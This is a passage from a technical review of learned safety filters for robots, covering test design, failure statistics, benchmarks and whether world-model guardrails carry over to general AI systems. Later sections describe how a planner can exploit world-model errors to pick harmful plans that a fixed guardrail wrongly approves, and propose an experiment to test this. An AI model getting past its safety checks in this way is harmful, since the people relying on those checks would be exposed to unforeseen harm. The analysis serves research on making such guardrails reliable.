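The number of overridden steps is an imperfect measure of how much a repair needlessly restricts the system, because some overrides were necessary. The measurement for worst-case training is more direct, since the researchers knew the car's true safe set and could count the safe states that the filter wrongly excluded.

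A filter that overrides more steps is not necessarily safer. In the stacked-block simulation, Seo and colleagues also tested a filter that had no measure of uncertainty but was trained with a general-purpose penalty against optimistic estimates. It overrode 55% of steps, and 41% of runs failed, the same share as without a filter. Another version used the networks' estimate of noise as its warning signal. It overrode about as many steps as UNISafe, 39%, but failed in 25% of runs, compared with 20% for UNISafe.

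How much a filter restricts a system by keeping it near the data also depends on how the method defines "near". In the car test of Tayal and colleagues, a filter that rejected states and actions unlike the demonstrations had a safe starting region covering 83% of the state space, and 93% of its episodes were safe. Their own filter, which never evaluates unrecorded actions in training but looks ahead along the recordings, was less restrictive and safer, with a starting region of 93% and 98% of episodes safe. Both filters had data from random steering all over the area, which few real robots can collect.

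Online validation's main advantage over the other repairs is that it needs no list of possible changes, but the change must show up in the measurements before the emergency. It can also cause needless stops, and the harm they do depends on the setting. *When World Models Lie* argues that an unfinished run is less harmful than a failed one, because the robot is intact and can try again. That is reasonable for a globe on a shelf, but on a road a needless stop can itself cause a collision, as it did with the two Zoox test cars.

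Adaptation restores performance best because it can let the robot take actions that a safety margin would rule out. Taylor and colleagues note that adaptive barrier functions can handle arbitrarily large errors in a model's parameters, but only if the errors belong to a restricted class. For example, a filter that estimates a drone's mass could adjust to a heavy parcel but still mispredict the drone's motion if the parcel swings.

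Of the learned repairs, only worst-case training could have protected a car braking on unfamiliar ice, but it would have made the car slower on every road. It protects only against what the designer let the opponent do in training. The walking policy in *MAGICS* was trained against pushes and uses no camera, so changes in colour don't affect it, but it can't see a gap in the floor.

An independent fallback was standard practice before learned filters. Fisac and colleagues describe a learning helicopter with a trained pilot who could take over at any time, a car that practised power slides on an empty track, and a drone that flew stunts inside a safety net. Unlike a human takeover, the net and the empty track work even if every prediction is wrong. Fisac and colleagues call handoffs to a human "notoriously prone to result in accidents". Uber and Avride both relied on an operator in the driver's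 seat.

Full thrust and an emergency stop are also partly independent of the learned model, since they need almost no modelling. But many tasks have no such simple fallback. A robot arm that stops while holding a tilted, open bag of sweets will keep spilling them. Any fallback must also be triggered in time, and if the trigger uses the learned model, the fallback depends on that model again.

Of the repairs, a recall comes last and has the widest reach. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox updated their cars between two days and about a month after the collisions, and each update applied to the whole fleet, including cars that had never been in that situation. But the repair is designed for an accident that has already happened and may not cover related ones.

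Engineers can combine repairs, for example by intervening whenever either ensemble disagreement or prediction error is high. If each signal misses 20% of dangers and blocks 10% of safe actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, the combination misses 4% of dangers and blocks 19% of safe actions. The tomato tests suggest that the two would complement each other, since disagreement reacted to the jerk and prediction error reacted to both the jerk and the old images. But their mistakes are related, because both signals use the latent state and neither can detect a block that the encoder has dropped. They would also both fail to detect that a drone's battery can no longer supply full thrust until the drone needed it.

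## How learned safety filters are tested and reported

Nobody can yet rank the repairs in the previous section, because each team tested its filter on a different robot and used different metrics. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes the same problem for learned robot controllers in general. Most researchers report a success rate, but many leave out the number of runs, the starting conditions and the definition of success, and few describe the failures.

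The definition of failure can change a test's result. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted the run as a failure and one as a success. A team testing a safety filter must similarly decide whether one sweet on the table counts as a spill.

A success rate also doesn't show how a controller failed. In one test, two controllers placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first failed mostly by not grasping the bar or by dropping it, while the second failed only by taking it to the wrong place. That difference matters if a filter is meant to prevent drops.

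Evaluations of safety filters need at least two measures, failures and task success, because a robot that never moves has no failures. Huriot and colleagues report violations, goals reached and use of the fallback policy. In their harder driving simulation, the adaptive filter had up to seven times fewer violations than a fixed threshold and reached at most 30% fewer goals, while using the fallback policy about as often. Readers can judge whether the reduction in violations justifies the lost goals, although the violation counts depend on a learned safety value that may be wrong.

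### What a small sample proves

If a filter fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to $3/n$. The table applies the formula to the sample sizes of some earlier tests. The last column shows what a perfect score would have proved, although none of these tests had a perfect score for every filter.

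| Test | Runs per condition | Source of the actions | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bag of sweets | 15 | Task policy | 18% |
| Tomato, harmful motions | 20 | Replayed recordings | 14% |
| Jenga tower | 50 | Replayed recordings | 6% |
| Ball in the maze, simulated | 150 | Planner | 2% |
| Stacked blocks, simulated | 1,000 | Task policy | 0.3% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a filter fails in less than 1% of runs takes 299 runs without a failure. At two minutes a run, testing one condition takes about ten hours, and a single failure among the 299 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6%. The adaptive filter had one collision in ten trials on the oily tarp with the fast running policy, so at the same confidence level its true collision rate could be as high as 39%.

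Comparisons between filters need even more data. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one controller flipped and served a pancake in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). The researchers still estimated an 11% probability that the second controller was actually better. With ten times as many runs and the same success rates, that probability would fall almost to zero.

The formula assumes independent runs. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a robot's inputs during one run are correlated. A car will probably meet only one kind of weather on a trip, so a thousand time steps from one drive are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

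The bound also applies only to the conditions that the runs sampled. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding controller from several fixed starting positions, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, they repeated the test from the same positions and it failed all eight times. If the success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in eight runs would have been about 1 in 4,400. The team had not meant to test a distribution shift, and might have blamed chance if the starting positions had not been matched.

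Success rates also depend on the mix of starting positions. Two shirt-folding controllers always succeeded from three of the five positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so a team could greatly change either controller's success rate by choosing the positions. Testing a safety filter mainly from easy starts can likewise inflate its success rate.

### Replayed motions and running policies

In a replay, the robot repeats recorded commands while the filter checks them, so every filter is tested on the same motions. Replaying a recorded collapse also guarantees that there is a failure to prevent. But all 50 motions in the Jenga test were harmful, so a filter that froze the arm at the first step would have scored perfectly. The tomato test also included 20 successful motions, which can reveal needless interventions.

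Testing a safety filter on recorded actions can't show whether it will make a robot get stuck. In a closed-loop test, the task policy observes the result of each intervention and then chooses its next action. If the filter refuses an action and the robot brakes, the policy is in nearly the same place with the same goal, so it may propose nearly the same action, which the filter refuses again. The robot stalls, but a log of separate actions would count each refusal as one small loss.

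In their ball-in-the-maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues measured refusals and stalls for the same three filter designs. They counted how many safe actions each filter refused in recordings of random pushes. They then let a planner steer the ball and counted the episodes in which it reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions. The planner-test figures cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal. The planner test of the separate safety encoder used a different classifier from the one that refused 16% of safe actions in the earlier comparison, so the table gives the refusal rate of the classifier used with the planner.

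| Latent state used by the filter | Safe recorded actions refused | Closed-loop episodes that stalled |
|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 30% | 61% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 68% |
| Separate safety encoder | 19% | 22% |

If the first filter had refused 30% of the planner's actions at random, the ball would still have carried out about 42 of its 60 actions. The 61% therefore suggests that the filter refused long series of actions in a row. The planner also proposes actions that differ from those in the recordings, because it steers towards a goal past walls and a block.

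Some of the stalls were probably unavoidable with this planner. A reference filter that read the block's exact position from the simulator also stalled in 22% of episodes. Without any filter, the ball never stalled, but it hit something before reaching the goal in 28% of episodes.

Replay can also overstate failures. After a filter intervenes, the recorded commands resume from a different position than the one where they were recorded, and they may lead the robot into danger that a policy responding to current observations would have avoided. Replays are useful for comparing how well filters catch a known danger, but they can't predict how often the robot will fail or complete its task.

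### How researchers choose the shift

Sinha and colleagues note that there is no generally agreed, precise definition of out-of-distribution data, and that engineers often use the term as a catch-all explanation after a model fails. The explanation is circular unless the team describes the change before the test. The usual tests make a simple change, such as showing a highway planner a roundabout, switching from day to night, or replacing cups with bowls, and each gives a result for only that change, whose size is unknown.

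Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, put a number on the size. Their robot arm learns by trial and error to plug in a USB connector without touching parts of a circuit board or pressing too hard. A network called a critic estimates the risk of each action and its own uncertainty, and a recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The filter has no dynamics model, so it is relevant here for its test design. For the shifted tests, the researchers rearranged the cables and added unfamiliar objects. They then calculated

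$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)},$$

where $z$ is the list of features that the critic computes from its inputs, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of these features in normal runs. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average in units of the usual spread. It averaged about 1.2 in normal runs and exceeded 8.5 in the changed ones.

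The published 1.2 is hard to compare with numbers from other papers because it probably involves a rescaling that the paper doesn't describe. For the data used to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the average squared distance equals the number of features. The critic's layers have 256 features, so the distance for a typical normal run would be near $\sqrt{256} = 16$.

The distance also fails to capture anything the critic fails to capture. In the maze, moving the block made a safe push dangerous but changed the world model's latent state by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes. A shift measured in that latent state would have been almost zero.

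With the cables rearranged, the critic flagged 57% of the unsafe runs, compared with 82% in normal conditions. It passed 91% of the safe runs, compared with 86% in normal conditions. A single accuracy figure would not have shown that nearly all the decline came from missed unsafe runs. These results come from testing the critic's predictions on separately collected runs. In the closed-loop experiment, the arm had 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session, compared with 35 with an older recovery method. The paper does not report that experiment at different degrees of shift.

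Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, graded the shift instead of measuring it. A Unitree Go2 had to cross an area with obstacles, steered by a learned policy. Before each command, a filter simulated a braking manoeuvre and checked that it would end safely. The policy trained on five maps with round obstacles of one size, and the team then ran 500 simulated episodes on each of three new layouts:

- Low-Shift kept the rows of the training maps but added obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas.
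- Medium-Shift had about as many obstacles with narrower passages between the rows.
- High-Shift had obstacles of different sizes, including a square one, and even tighter gaps.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal. SEA-Nav and CBF-RL are earlier methods, and all the methods in the table ran with their filters on.

| Method | Training maps | Low-Shift | Medium-Shift | High-Shift |
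|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SEA-Nav | 91.2% | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0% |
| CBF-RL | 84.8% | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% |

A test on the training maps or on Low-Shift alone would have favoured SEA-Nav over CBF-RL, but on High-Shift every SEA-Nav episode ended in a fall or a collision. The ranking of two versions of SAFTER also reversed between Medium-Shift and High-Shift. The variant that solved its safety condition with a numerical optimiser scored 75.0% on Medium-Shift, against 88.6% for the standard version, but 67.4% against 61.4% on High-Shift.

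The grades have no common scale because the number, spacing and shape of the obstacles change together. The grades also test the learned policy more than the filter. The filter uses hand-written equations and detects obstacles with a laser scan, so a new layout does not make its model wrong the way ice or a heavy parcel would.

In simulation, Cinun and Hu counted timeouts separately from failures. On the real robot, they ran 30 trials on each of two maps but reported only the successes, 22 and 23. The other 15 trials may have ended in a collision or run out of time, and for a safety filter that difference matters more than the success rate.

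The tests of the car in a corridor had a simpler design that avoids several of these problems. They varied one physical quantity, friction, in known units, so a reader can find the point at which protection begins to fail. But this is easy only in a simulator and for changes that a single number can describe.

### Benchmarks and standards

A shared benchmark would let different teams test their filters on the same shifts. Sinha and colleagues call for a range of benchmarks with closed-loop tests and scenarios that developers have not seen, chosen to resemble the failures of mature robots in real use. The open-source safe-control-gym provides simulated cart and drone tasks in which researchers can disturb the system and vary its physics, though they still choose the changes themselves.

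*ControlledShifts* (2026) offers three benchmarks for software that predicts the paths of road users. One adds irrelevant vehicles and people, one concentrates on hidden dangers that the car must anticipate, and one holds back certain road layouts from training. All three score the prediction, not what a planner or filter does with it.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a filter that uses a learned forecast to block unsafe actions, on simulated diabetes patients who differ from those in training. The paper warns that users may rely too much on such a filter when its model fails under unmodelled disturbances, and that researchers may tune their methods to the simulator in ways that reduce real safety. It recommends adding noise and rare events to the simulator as well as changing its parameters.

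For automated driving, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A learned filter operating outside its training data can create such hazards. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The safety case could state which distribution shifts the tests did and did not cover.

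### Failures that nobody publishes

There seems to be no study of how many failed tests of safety filters go unpublished. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say only that researchers rarely release the data from their evaluations, even when they release training data and models.

Selective publication could have a large effect when samples are small. Suppose ten teams each test a filter that fails in 10% of runs, and each does 15 runs. The chance that a given team sees no failures is $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, so about two of the ten will see none. If only those two publish, the published results will show no failures.

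The set of published failures is also biased. LatentSafe's Jenga collapses, the jerked tomatoes and Agile But Safe's collisions on the tarp all come from papers that propose a newer filter. Researchers proposing a new filter have a reason to publish an older one's failures and to choose conditions in which theirs does better. The M&Ms test is more unusual, because Nakamura and colleagues reported a failure of their own filter. Unlike carmakers, which US law requires to report safety defects to the regulator, a laboratory can leave a bad result unpublished.

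### A checklist for reports

The recommendations of Kress-Gazit and colleagues and of Sinha and colleagues, together with the strengths and gaps of the tests above, suggest that a report on a learned safety filter should do the following:

1. Define a failure, a success and an unfinished run before testing, and let someone other than the author of the definitions judge the runs.
2. Give the number of runs for each condition with an interval for the failure rate, and count whole runs instead of time steps.
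3. Say what differs from the training data, by how much and who chose the change.
4. Test the same filter under unchanged conditions and at several degrees of change.
5. Start all filters from the same positions in one session, in mixed order, without telling the evaluator which one is active.
6. Run the task policy in closed loop, and label results from replayed motions as such.
7. List failures, unfinished runs and interventions separately, on hardware as well as in simulation.
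8. Describe how the failures happened, and release the recordings of all runs.

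## What this evidence says about guardrail costs in general AI systems

A robot's safety filter checks one machine doing a narrow range of tasks. Some AI researchers propose similar checks, or guardrails, for general systems that would handle many kinds of tasks in many places, and call the result safe by design. These guardrails would also judge an action by the outcome a world model predicts, so the robot failures are relevant to them. There seems to be no published test of such a guardrail on a general system, so applying the robot evidence to general systems relies largely on analogy.

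### LeCun's proposal

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model. A planner proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module assigns each predicted state a cost, which is higher for worse states. The planner adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost, carries out the first action or the first few, and then plans again.

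The cost of a state $s$ is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The terms $\mathrm{IC}_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which engineers write in advance and training can't change. For a robot, they would penalise hazards such as excessive force or dangerous heat. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also includes violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things penalised. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ make up the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed so the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour.

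Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task. Because the weighted costs are added together, a lower cost on one term can offset a higher cost on another. Suppose a safe plan has a task cost of 10 and no guardrail cost, while a harmful plan has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 5. The system picks the plan with the lowest total, so it picks the harmful plan, at 9. If the configurator doubles the guardrail's weight, the harmful plan's total rises to 14 and the system picks the safe plan.

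LeCun's later statements describe guardrails more like limits. In slides from March 2024, he called for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design, "not by fine-tuning" (LeCun (2024)). Crest Africa reported that in August 2025 he said engineers should hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails" such as "don't run people over". He then left Meta to found AMI Labs in Paris, according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*. In 2026 AMI Labs described world models that agents use to plan "subject to safety guardrails", for uses including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare, but it did not explain how the guardrails work.

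With limits instead of a weighted sum, the planner solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(\hat s_t) \le 0, \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t),$$

where $g_k$ is positive when a state breaks guardrail $k$. No gain elsewhere can now pay for a violation. But the guardrail still applies to $\hat s_t$, the state that the learned model $\hat f$ predicts.

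A chemical plant's guardrail might reject any plan predicted to raise the pressure above 10 bar. A world model trained on months of ordinary operation could predict that closing a valve will raise the pressure to 8 bar, when a new raw material in the vessel means it will actually reach 12 bar. The guardrail would approve the plan, even though the guardrail itself is correct and no training has altered it.

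LeCun's agent can also act without planning, using a policy trained to copy the planner's choices. In that mode, neither the world model nor the cost module checks an action before the agent takes it. The guardrails then help only to the extent that the policy still behaves like the planner.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Producing the guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification.

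The guarantee is defined relative to the world model, so the model must cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them by allowing for more outcomes than can really happen. The hand-set error bound on the Hummingbird drone was meant to do this, but the fan's disturbance exceeded it. Too wide a limit, however, made Seo and Bajcsy's worst-case filter reject most safe states.

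The world model needs only the detail required by the specification and the settings where people use the system. This makes it easier to build for a narrow system with a known setting, such as one pump in one plant, than for a general system, whose designers do not know all its settings in advance.

World models that are both learned and open to formal analysis still seem to be at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a February 2026 position paper, presents them as a vision for the next generation of agents. It cites partial results, including world models whose simplification error researchers can measure and learned local models that support guaranteed safe improvements to a policy. These results support the paper's claim that the approach is feasible, but none of them is a verified world model for a general system.

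### How the parts correspond

| Robot safety filter | LeCun's agent | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure set | Guardrail terms in the intrinsic cost | Safety specification |
| Learned dynamics model | World model | World model |
| Safety value function | Critic | Verifier's guarantee |
| Fallback policy | Planner, which looks for another plan | Not part of the definition |

The match is loosest in the last row. LeCun's agent has no separate fallback policy, so after a rejection the planner keeps searching for a plan the model predicts is acceptable. This gives it more chances to find a plan that looks safe only because of a model error.

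Suppose the chemical plant's planner has 1,000 candidate plans, all of which would actually raise the pressure to 11 bar. The model's predictions are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, so about 23 plans will have a predicted pressure below 10 bar. The guardrail removes the other 977, including every plan whose prediction was accurate, and the planner picks the cheapest of the 23.

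### The case that the failures carry over

The proof by Mootz and colleagues applies directly to a guardrail cost on a predicted latent state, because it covers any function of the latent state and the action. Such a cost can't distinguish a harmful case from a harmless one if the encoder has merged the two. The proof doesn't establish how often a broad world model will merge such cases.

There is reason to expect some merging because AMI Labs wants its models to ignore unpredictable details of sensor data. Ignoring the movement of leaves is sensible, but a hazard can also be an unpredictable detail, such as whether an opaque bottle is full. LeCun's training rule partly counteracts this because it also trains the model to keep as much information as possible in its latent state.

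His configurator adds another risk, because it directs perception towards what matters for the current task. Fetching a pan does not require a robot to track a cat on the floor, but a guardrail against stepping on animals does. Engineers could make perception always keep such information, for example by adding a separate safety encoder like the one in the ball-in-the-maze test.

A fixed guardrail cost also depends on the latent state keeping its meaning. For example, a guardrail may use one number in the latent state that represents the distance to the nearest person, and further training of the encoder may change what that number represents. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the encoder, but then it can't learn new things. If they refit the guardrail instead, it is no longer fixed.

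The claim that a planner will exploit model errors rests on an analogy with robots. The best robot evidence is the stacked-block simulation, in which LatentSafe made one task policy fail more often. A general planner may search harder than the robot filters did. LeCun's planner can use gradients through the world model to adjust each action to lower the predicted cost, so it does not have to find an error by chance.

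LeCun's 2022 paper attributes model error to limited training data, limited model capacity and missing state information, and suggests sampling several possible futures and choosing a plan whose cost is low on average and varies little. This only covers futures that the model has learned to generate, so it would not have helped the simulated car on the fast patch, whose model had only seen normal speed. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable a prediction is. UNISafe's ensemble does this, but on the fast patch its networks agreed on the wrong answer.

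### Where general systems may be worse off

A team that builds a filter for a robot arm can easily label failures such as a fallen Jenga tower. Violations of "Don't run people over" may be almost as easy to label, but LeCun also suggests an intrinsic cost that makes an agent find people's pain unpleasant, and there is no agreed way to measure that. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design could lead to a controllable and kind system only if researchers solve a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. This objection would stand even if the world model were perfect.

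Many robots can also retreat to a safe state, such as standing still. A system that runs a chemical plant may have no such state within reach, because stopping halfway can be dangerous. A software agent can stop drafting a report at any time, but it can't always stop safely after making half of a set of linked payments.

Some AI systems are meant to seek out unfamiliar conditions. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes searching a predictive model for the interventions that would give a chemical compound a desired property. A new compound is valuable partly because nobody has made it before, so a filter that avoids unfamiliar states would block much of the useful work. An agent's actions can also make its model's predictions wrong, as when a trading system buys a large amount of a stock and raises the price it had predicted.

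Caution also conflicts with exploration. LeCun argues that a system should take actions whose outcomes it can't predict well, observe the results and correct its model, but UNISafe avoids these actions. Dyna-SAuR, which widens a robot's familiar region in rounds, combines exploration with caution, but so far it works less well in systems with many state variables.

### The case that they do not carry over directly

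The robot studies used small, narrow datasets, with at most 3,000 runs for the robot arms and a single bag of sweets for LatentSafe. A model trained on many objects might have learned that stiff bags move differently, and then a bag of M&Ms would not have been new to it. LeCun similarly argues that people can use their sense of physics to predict that driving too fast in a turn will end badly, without thousands of trials.

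A general system might also be able to ask a person for help, look up the properties of a new raw material, or run a small test first. In software, it can sometimes try an action on a copy and undo it. UNISafe's halt, in which the arm waits for a person, is a simple version of this. All these options require the system to notice that something is unfamiliar, which UNISafe failed to do on the fast patch.

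An imperfect guardrail can still prevent harm, as LatentSafe did with the familiar bag. The robot evidence therefore shows that guardrail costs offer weaker protection than the phrase "safe by design" suggests, not that they are useless. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the risk to that of flying, but engineers test an aircraft for a stated range of speeds and loads, and a general system has no such range.

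### What large world models get wrong

How much broader training helps is partly an empirical question. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, ranging from robot manipulation to Atari games, and kept ten further tasks for testing. Their full dataset has 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what the simulator does, and they describe three kinds:

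- The encoder may replace an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one. In a new maze, it might place the agent and the goal correctly but show the walls of a maze from the training data. A guardrail against hitting walls would then check the wrong walls.
- The predicted future may hardly depend on the action. A guardrail would then give a harmful plan and a harmless one nearly the same score.
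- A longer prediction may drift into something impossible, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. The simulated car that jumped out of a forbidden rectangle was an error of this kind.

After training on 200 tasks, the model generalised very poorly to the ten new ones. The typical squared error of its reconstructed images was more than 100 times as large as on a set of familiar tasks. Its predicted videos were much less accurate than a video that repeated the last frame. Giving every task equal weight in training improved predictions on the familiar tasks but not on the new ones.

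Other results in the same paper support broad training. Hansen and Wang tested four publicly available encoder-decoder pairs, trained on datasets several orders of magnitude larger. All four reconstructed images from both sets of tasks about equally well, with differences below 1 decibel, compared with 21 decibels for the model's own pair. This suggests that enough data can make unfamiliar scenes rare for the encoder, but it does not show that the same holds for predicting what an action will do. The arm with the M&Ms still failed, even though its encoder was pretrained on a large image collection.

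The model also adapted quickly, and with 50 trajectories per new task its predictions became better than repeating the last frame. Its planning score (maximum 1) rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with recordings of expert behaviour and to 0.33 with recordings the system had collected by seeking out its own likely errors. Recordings of random actions also made the predictions much better, but the planning score fell to 0.23. Each score comes from only 30 episodes, so the drop may be noise, but better average predictions do not guarantee better plans. Collecting data where the model is likely to be wrong is harmless in a simulator, but a deployed system would have to do it in the real world, where its errors could cause harm.

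Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that need no labels. One measures how much the prediction varies when the model starts from different random noise. Another measures how much a predicted latent state changes after being decoded into an image and encoded again. Each signal correlated at about 0.8 with prediction error on 9,000 held-out sequences from familiar tasks. If signal and error were jointly normal with that correlation, flagging the 10% of predictions with the highest signal would catch about nine in ten of the worst 1% of errors.

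That estimate applies to recorded behaviour, not to plans selected by a search. A planner that has to avoid flagged plans will choose among the unflagged ones, which include the errors the signal missed. The signals also use only the model's inputs and predictions, so they could miss a change like the fast patch at least until the changed motion appears in the camera images.

The paper concludes that hallucination is inherently a data coverage problem. The bag of M&Ms fits this view. The fast patch fits only if "coverage" includes the physics as well as states and actions, because the recordings already covered the car's positions and steering. Hansen and Wang say it is an open question whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

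*HalluWorld* (May 2026) treats hallucination as a failure of world modelling and reports that many kinds, in areas such as memory and causality, remain unsolved for frontier models. It tests the beliefs that models state, not the plans they carry out.

*MEND* (2026) describes a way to find the suspicious parts of a predicted latent state without labels. The software can then move those parts towards valid-looking values or log the prediction for later retraining. Correction is risky for a guardrail because a strange prediction is a warning, and correcting it could produce a familiar, safe-looking state that is still wrong. A cautious design would reject the plan and log the prediction.

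### An experiment that would test the analogy

It is untested whether a planner with a broad world model still finds harmful plans that pass a fixed guardrail. Hansen and Wang released their model, data and code, and their tasks run in live simulators, so other researchers could test this without building a new system. Their planner already searches 32 steps ahead and replans every 16 steps, but they report no tests with a guardrail.

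Researchers could write a guardrail for each task, such as a region that the robot must not enter, and freeze it. The planner would check the guardrail on predicted states, and the simulator would record whether the robot really entered the region. Counting violations in the simulator avoids the weakness of the ACoFi tests, which counted them with the learned safety value. The main comparisons would be:

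1. Replace the world model with the simulator itself. If violations remain, the guardrail or the planner is at fault and not the learned model.
2. Compare random plans that pass the guardrail with plans that the planner has optimised, and increase the number of candidates it considers.
3. Train models of the same size on 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks, then test them on the same held-out tasks.
4. Change the physics without changing the images, as in the fast patch.
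5. Repeat the tests with a warning signal that rejects uncertain plans, and count unfinished tasks as well as violations.

If the analogy holds, optimised plans will break the guardrail more often than random plans that also passed it, and the gap will grow as the search gets stronger. If broad training solves the problem, the gap will shrink towards zero as the number of training tasks rises, including on the held-out tasks. Tests with changed physics would show whether any improvement extends beyond unfamiliar scenes. Distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate at the usual statistical standards takes about 2,300 runs per condition, which is practical in a simulator but not on a real robot arm.

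The result would apply to world models for simulated control tasks. Systems that act through language, software or other people would need their own study, and researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a violation.
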